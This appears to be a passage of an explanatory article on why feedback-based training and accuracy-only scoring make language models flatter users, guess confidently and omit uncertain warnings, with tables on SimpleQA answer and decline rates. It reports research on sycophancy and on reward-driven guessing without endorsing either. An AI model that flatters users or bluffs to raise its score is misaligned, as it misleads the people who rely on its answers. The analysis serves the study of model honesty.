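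OpenAI's account is good evidence that user approval can rise while a model gets worse, since the company had little reason to invent it. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company didn't publish the weight it gave each reward or separate tests of each change. Sycophancy also overlaps only partly with factual error. A model makes a factual error when it agrees that ibuprofen is harmless with aspirin, but not necessarily when it praises a bad poem.

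### Users and paid raters

Users who click thumbs-up are judging replies to their own questions, often about their own lives. If they believe something false, they are likely to welcome a reply that agrees with it. They have no guidelines to follow and usually no reason to check a claim before clicking. Most developers can't ask them later to cite a source.

Paid raters mostly judge answers to other people's questions, so they have less reason to enjoy flattery. A developer can tell them to put accuracy first, require a source for each verdict and test them with gold questions. They have their own weaknesses, particularly working to deadlines, but a developer can do more about those than about a user's wish for reassurance.

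Users have an important advantage because they may find out whether the advice worked. A programmer, for example, can tell within hours whether a suggested fix solved the problem. Users usually give a thumbs-up before they know this, so asking them the next day might produce a better label. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Chandna and colleagues rely on the same distinction. They say that training on user feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in real products, but doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows the same for paid raters. Arena's votes fall in between, because the voters asked the questions themselves but at least compare a flattering reply with another one.

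### True answers the model cannot know

Even perfectly accurate labels can make a model less truthful. Suppose a local historian checks a small town's archive and writes an answer saying that the town's footbridge opened in 1931, a date that was not in the model's earlier training data. After training on thousands of similar examples, the model may memorise the dates, but it can also learn the simpler pattern of answering any question about an obscure bridge with a specific year. When someone asks about a bridge that was not in its training data, it will probably make up a year.

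*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier research that found this kind of imitation. After fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), models' responses to unfamiliar questions resembled those they had learned for unfamiliar examples. The paper also cites a finding that models make up more information as the share of new facts in the training data grows. If imitation is the cause, a developer could make use of it by pairing some unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" and an explanation of where to look.

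Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also make it less accurate on facts it already knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), researchers trained a model on a mixture of facts it knew and facts it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. Its accuracy on these reached 93% as it learned the format of the questions, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When the researchers left the new facts out, accuracy stayed stable, which shows that the drop came from training on unfamiliar facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

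Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which, similarly, fine-tuning on new information reduced made-up answers at first and increased them later. Developers could therefore stop training early, or check what a model knows before writing demonstrations for it. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* proposes an easier remedy called KnownPatch, which adds a small number of facts the model already knows late in training and reduces its tendency to make things up.

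When a fact-checker corrects a date in an answer, the training example becomes accurate, but the model may learn to state dates just as confidently when it has no source. Training the model to look the date up, with the source included in the example, may be better.

### Scoring that rewards a guess

Some false answers have nothing to do with raters. Kalai and colleagues show that training on text alone leads a model to make errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, even if every sentence in the text is true. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong before any further training. This is because the number of facts that appear only once indicates how many others never appeared.

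Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. But if a correct answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, then a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Even a birthday guessed at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a striking example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

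| Result | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini on the usual measure, the share of questions answered correctly, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. When GPT-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46% of the time (22/48), compared with 24% for o4-mini. If each correct answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, the newer model would score −4 and the older one −51. Declining every question would score 0, which is better than either model.

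Most of the people behind this argument worked at OpenAI, and the scoring they recommend favours OpenAI's newer model, but the arithmetic is the same whoever does it. It also applies to labels. If a factuality form gives credit only for true claims, a model gets credit for a lucky guess about the footbridge's date and none for answering that the date is unknown. Preference labels often have the same effect because raters strongly dislike refusals.

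The remedy is to penalise wrong answers more than declining to answer, as Microsoft AI's reward for factual questions does. If a wrong answer loses L points, answering raises the model's expected score only when p, its chance of being right, is above L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. A high threshold suits a question about combining medicines, while a low one may be fine for a pub quiz.

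### The price of fewer errors

A model that makes fewer errors may also give fewer correct answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, measured this trade-off in four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the models' published scores with and without a one-point penalty for errors.

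| Model | Correct, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% and 61% | 28% and 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% and 42% | 44% and 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% and 36% | 47% and 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% and 34% | 30% and 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed about 30 wrong answers and seven correct ones per 100 questions. Gemini 3 Pro had the worst ratio, with 19 wrong answers and ten correct ones removed. Even at that ratio, the check is worthwhile if a wrong answer does a little more than half as much harm as a correct answer does good. But the check lowered the share of correct answers for every model, so a developer who wanted to top an ordinary accuracy ranking would leave it out.

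The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question, so that a model could adjust how readily it guessed. The check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero, where the models had to choose the better answer instead of declining. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they were still far too confident even with the penalty stated in the question.

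This experiment changed how the models answered without retraining them, so it shows the size of the trade-off, not what better labels can achieve. It also covers only short questions, where a model either answers or declines. In a long answer, a model can avoid errors by leaving claims out. Suppose it could make eight claims that are each 95% likely to be true and two that are each 50% likely. If it makes all ten, about 86% will be true on average. If it drops the two doubtful ones, the figure rises to 95%. Dropping five of the safer claims as well would keep the figure at 95% but make the answer much less useful.

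A model rewarded only for the share of its claims that are true can score higher by dropping doubtful claims, even useful ones. One of these might be the warning that ibuprofen can harm the heart, which a patient would want to hear even if it were somewhat uncertain. An expert's rubric can prevent this omission by giving points for the warning.

Results from DeepSeek and Skywork don't show whether expert rubrics make a trained model more truthful. DeepSeek reported better results after replacing its conventional reward model with rubric-based judging, but this changed the judge as well as the labels, so the labels alone may not explain the improvement. Skywork's raters produced better reward models when they had search engines and chatbots, but the scores measured how well those reward models judged answers, not whether a language model trained with them made fewer false claims.

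For a convincing test, researchers would train three copies of one model on the same prompts and pairs of answers, using skimmed ratings for one copy, careful ratings for another and expert ratings for the third. They would then count the true claims, false claims and important omissions in each copy's answers to new questions, and measure how often the remaining errors fool careful raters who have enough time. They should also repeat the test with the same budget for each set of labels, because skimmed ratings are much cheaper than careful ones.
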